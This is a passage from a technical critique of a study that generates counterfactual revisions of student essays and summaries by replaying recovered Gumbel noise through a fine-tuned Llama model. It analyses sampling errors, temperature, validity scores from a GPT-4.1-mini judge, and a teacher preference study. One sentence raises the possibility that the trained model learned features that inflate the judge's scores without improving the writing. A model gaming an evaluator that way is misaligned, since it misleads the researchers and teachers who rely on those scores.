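
The exact procedure draws the winning sum of logit and noise from a Gumbel distribution. McNichols and colleagues instead draw the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, conditioned on that token's logit plus noise exceeding the largest logit. They present this as a practical variant that avoids computing the normalizing constant $Z$. This saves almost no computation, because $Z$ is one sum over logits the program already has.

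The condition excludes noise that could have produced the text. A token can win with a sum below the largest logit if the noise of every other token was low as well. With log probabilities as logits, and $p_{\max}$ as the probability of the most likely token, this happens with probability

$$P(M < \log p_{\max}) = \exp(-1/p_{\max}),$$

where $M$ is the winning sum. In the invented Louvre example, $p_{\max}$ is 0.7 and the probability is 0.24, so the variant leaves out about a quarter of the cases. With $\beta = 1$, it would keep Paris in 51% of the Paris strings instead of 43%.

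The error is larger, and goes in the other direction, when many tokens are about equally likely. The observed token's logit plus noise then has to exceed the same sum for every other token, and the highest of those sums is usually far above the largest logit. Suppose twenty tokens each have a probability of 0.05, and a new prompt lowers the observed token to 0.04 and raises the rest equally. With exact noise, the token would stay the same 80% of the time. With noise from the variant, it would stay the same only 26% of the time, by the same calculation as for the Louvre string. A test with an unchanged model wouldn't detect the error.

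The second departure is the factor $\beta$, which multiplies the noise and so amounts to sampling at temperature $\beta$. The noise comes from a model at temperature 1, but the replay runs at 0.1 or 0.05. In the Louvre example with $\beta = 0.1$, a string containing Rome would almost always change to Paris even if nothing else had changed, because Rome's noise would have to exceed that of Paris by 12.5 instead of 1.25 for Rome to remain.

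Shrinking the noise solves the problem with spelling mistakes. The mistake's noise of 9.8 now adds only about one unit to its logit, so the mistake returns only if its logit under the new prompt is already close to the leading word's. For the same reason, the recovered noise mostly affects choices between options with similar logits, such as two equally natural phrases. Once the new text is longer than the old one, the algorithm as printed uses fresh noise without multiplying it by $\beta$, so the temperature jumps from 0.1 back to 1.

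The result is therefore a controlled revision, not a strict counterfactual. McNichols and colleagues partly accept this. They describe their texts as counterfactuals "under a proxy autoregressive SCM", in which a language model stands in for the student, and note that real writers plan ahead and revise.

### Similarity and scores

McNichols and colleagues used two collections of student writing that experts had scored. One has 4,689 summaries that American students in grades 3 to 12 wrote of short reading passages. The other has 2,279 essays by university students learning English. For each method, they generated 2,000 revised summaries and 1,200 revised essays from texts they had held back from training.

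They measured similarity as one minus the normalized character-level edit distance between the two texts. Validity is how well the requested score agrees with the score the new text receives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares their method with three ways of prompting the same Llama model without further training. One prompt asks for minimal edits, another adds examples of each score, and the third tells the model to identify the words behind the current score and replace them.

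| Method | Summaries, similarity | Summaries, validity | Essays, similarity | Essays, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Examples of each score | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Identify and replace | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Gumbel Machine | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The Gumbel Machine had the highest validity on both collections. Identify-and-replace stayed closer to the summaries, but its revisions hardly reflected the requested score. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, identify-and-replace scored 0.477 and 0.405 on the essays, almost the same as the Gumbel Machine with Llama.

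The validity scores come from GPT-4.1-mini, which McNichols and colleagues trained to imitate the experts. This judge model's agreement with the experts was 0.62 on the summaries, close to the 0.64 between two human raters, and 0.60 on the essays. That agreement is good, but it was measured on texts by students, and the judge was scoring revisions by a model. The judge and the preference training also used the same sets of scores, so the Llama model may have picked up features that raise the judge's scores but wouldn't raise a teacher's.

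The validity measure also includes requests that a teacher would rarely make. McNichols and colleagues sampled all changes of score equally, including from 4 down to 1, and a model that always writes well does badly when asked to lower a score. When they requested only the top score of 4, in preparation for a study with teachers, revisions from the minimal-edit prompt scored 3.68 on average, and those from the Gumbel Machine scored 3.64. Much of the gap in validity may therefore come from requests for worse writing.

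### When the recovered noise helped

The next table separates the effects of replay and training, all with the Llama model and a prompt that contains the student's text.

| Training | Noise | Summaries, similarity | Summaries, validity | Essays, similarity | Essays, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fresh | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| None | Recovered | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
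| Supervised | Fresh | 0.382 | 0.151 | 0.290 | 0.102 |
| Supervised | Recovered | 0.795 | −0.026 | 0.733 | −0.005 |
| Supervised and preference | Fresh | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Supervised and preference | Recovered | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the validity comes from preference training. For the fully trained model, recovered noise raised the similarity of the summaries by 0.07 and lowered their validity by 0.02. On the essays, it raised similarity by 0.25 and lowered validity by 0.20.

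After supervised training alone, replay copied most of the student's text regardless of the requested score. McNichols and colleagues think that the untrained model assigns student writing such low probability that the noise is "residual-like", meaning that it mostly records the model's errors, and that training on student texts makes the noise more meaningful. Another, simpler explanation for the fourth row is that the requested score had little effect on the model's text after supervised training, as the low validity with fresh noise shows. Changing the score in the prompt then hardly changes the probabilities, and replaying noise through nearly the same probabilities gives nearly the same text.

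Low temperature could account for part of the similarity, because a model that samples at 0.1 with the student's text in its prompt may copy more of it. McNichols and colleagues don't report a comparison with fresh noise at the same temperature, which would show how much. Their other tests suggest that temperature is not the whole explanation. Similarity rose as they increased $\beta$ towards 1, whereas a higher temperature with fresh noise should make copying less exact. Raising the logits of all the words in the student's text, a simpler way to encourage copying, gave a narrower range of trade-offs between similarity and validity.

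The noise works only when the prompt also contains the student's text. With the untrained model and $\beta = 1$, the average similarity was 0.612 when the prompt contained the text in both stages and 0.331 when it contained the text in neither. Without the text in the prompt, the model assigns low probability to many of the student's words, so the noise recovered for them is extreme, and after the first insertion that noise is applied at the wrong positions.

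One of the printed examples shows how much the prompt contributes. A student's 48-word summary about civil service jobs ends with a sentence that begins "This process is time consuming". The revision adds several phrases, so its version of this sentence starts at the 58th word, where the printed algorithm has run out of recovered noise. The sentence still closely follows the student's, with "out ways" corrected to "outweigh", so the model must have copied it from the prompt.

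### What the teachers preferred

Four people with experience teaching English in American schools compared the Gumbel Machine's revisions of 50 student summaries with those from the minimal-edit prompt, without knowing which method had produced which revision. In the 200 comparisons, they judged the Gumbel Machine's revision more similar to the student's text 64 times, the minimal-edit prompt's 39 times, and the two equally similar 97 times. Their judgments of how much the revisions improved the writing, and of how useful they would be for teaching, did not differ significantly between the two methods.

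When a teacher found the Gumbel Machine's revision more similar, they usually found it more useful too (47 times, against 16 for the other revision and one tie). McNichols and colleagues conclude that similarity makes feedback more useful. But in the same 64 cases the teachers also said, by 44 to 17, that this revision improved the writing more, although the two methods had received almost equal scores. A teacher who liked one revision may have rated it higher on everything. The teachers also agreed only weakly about similarity (a coefficient of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because one answered "same" for 36 of the 50 pairs.
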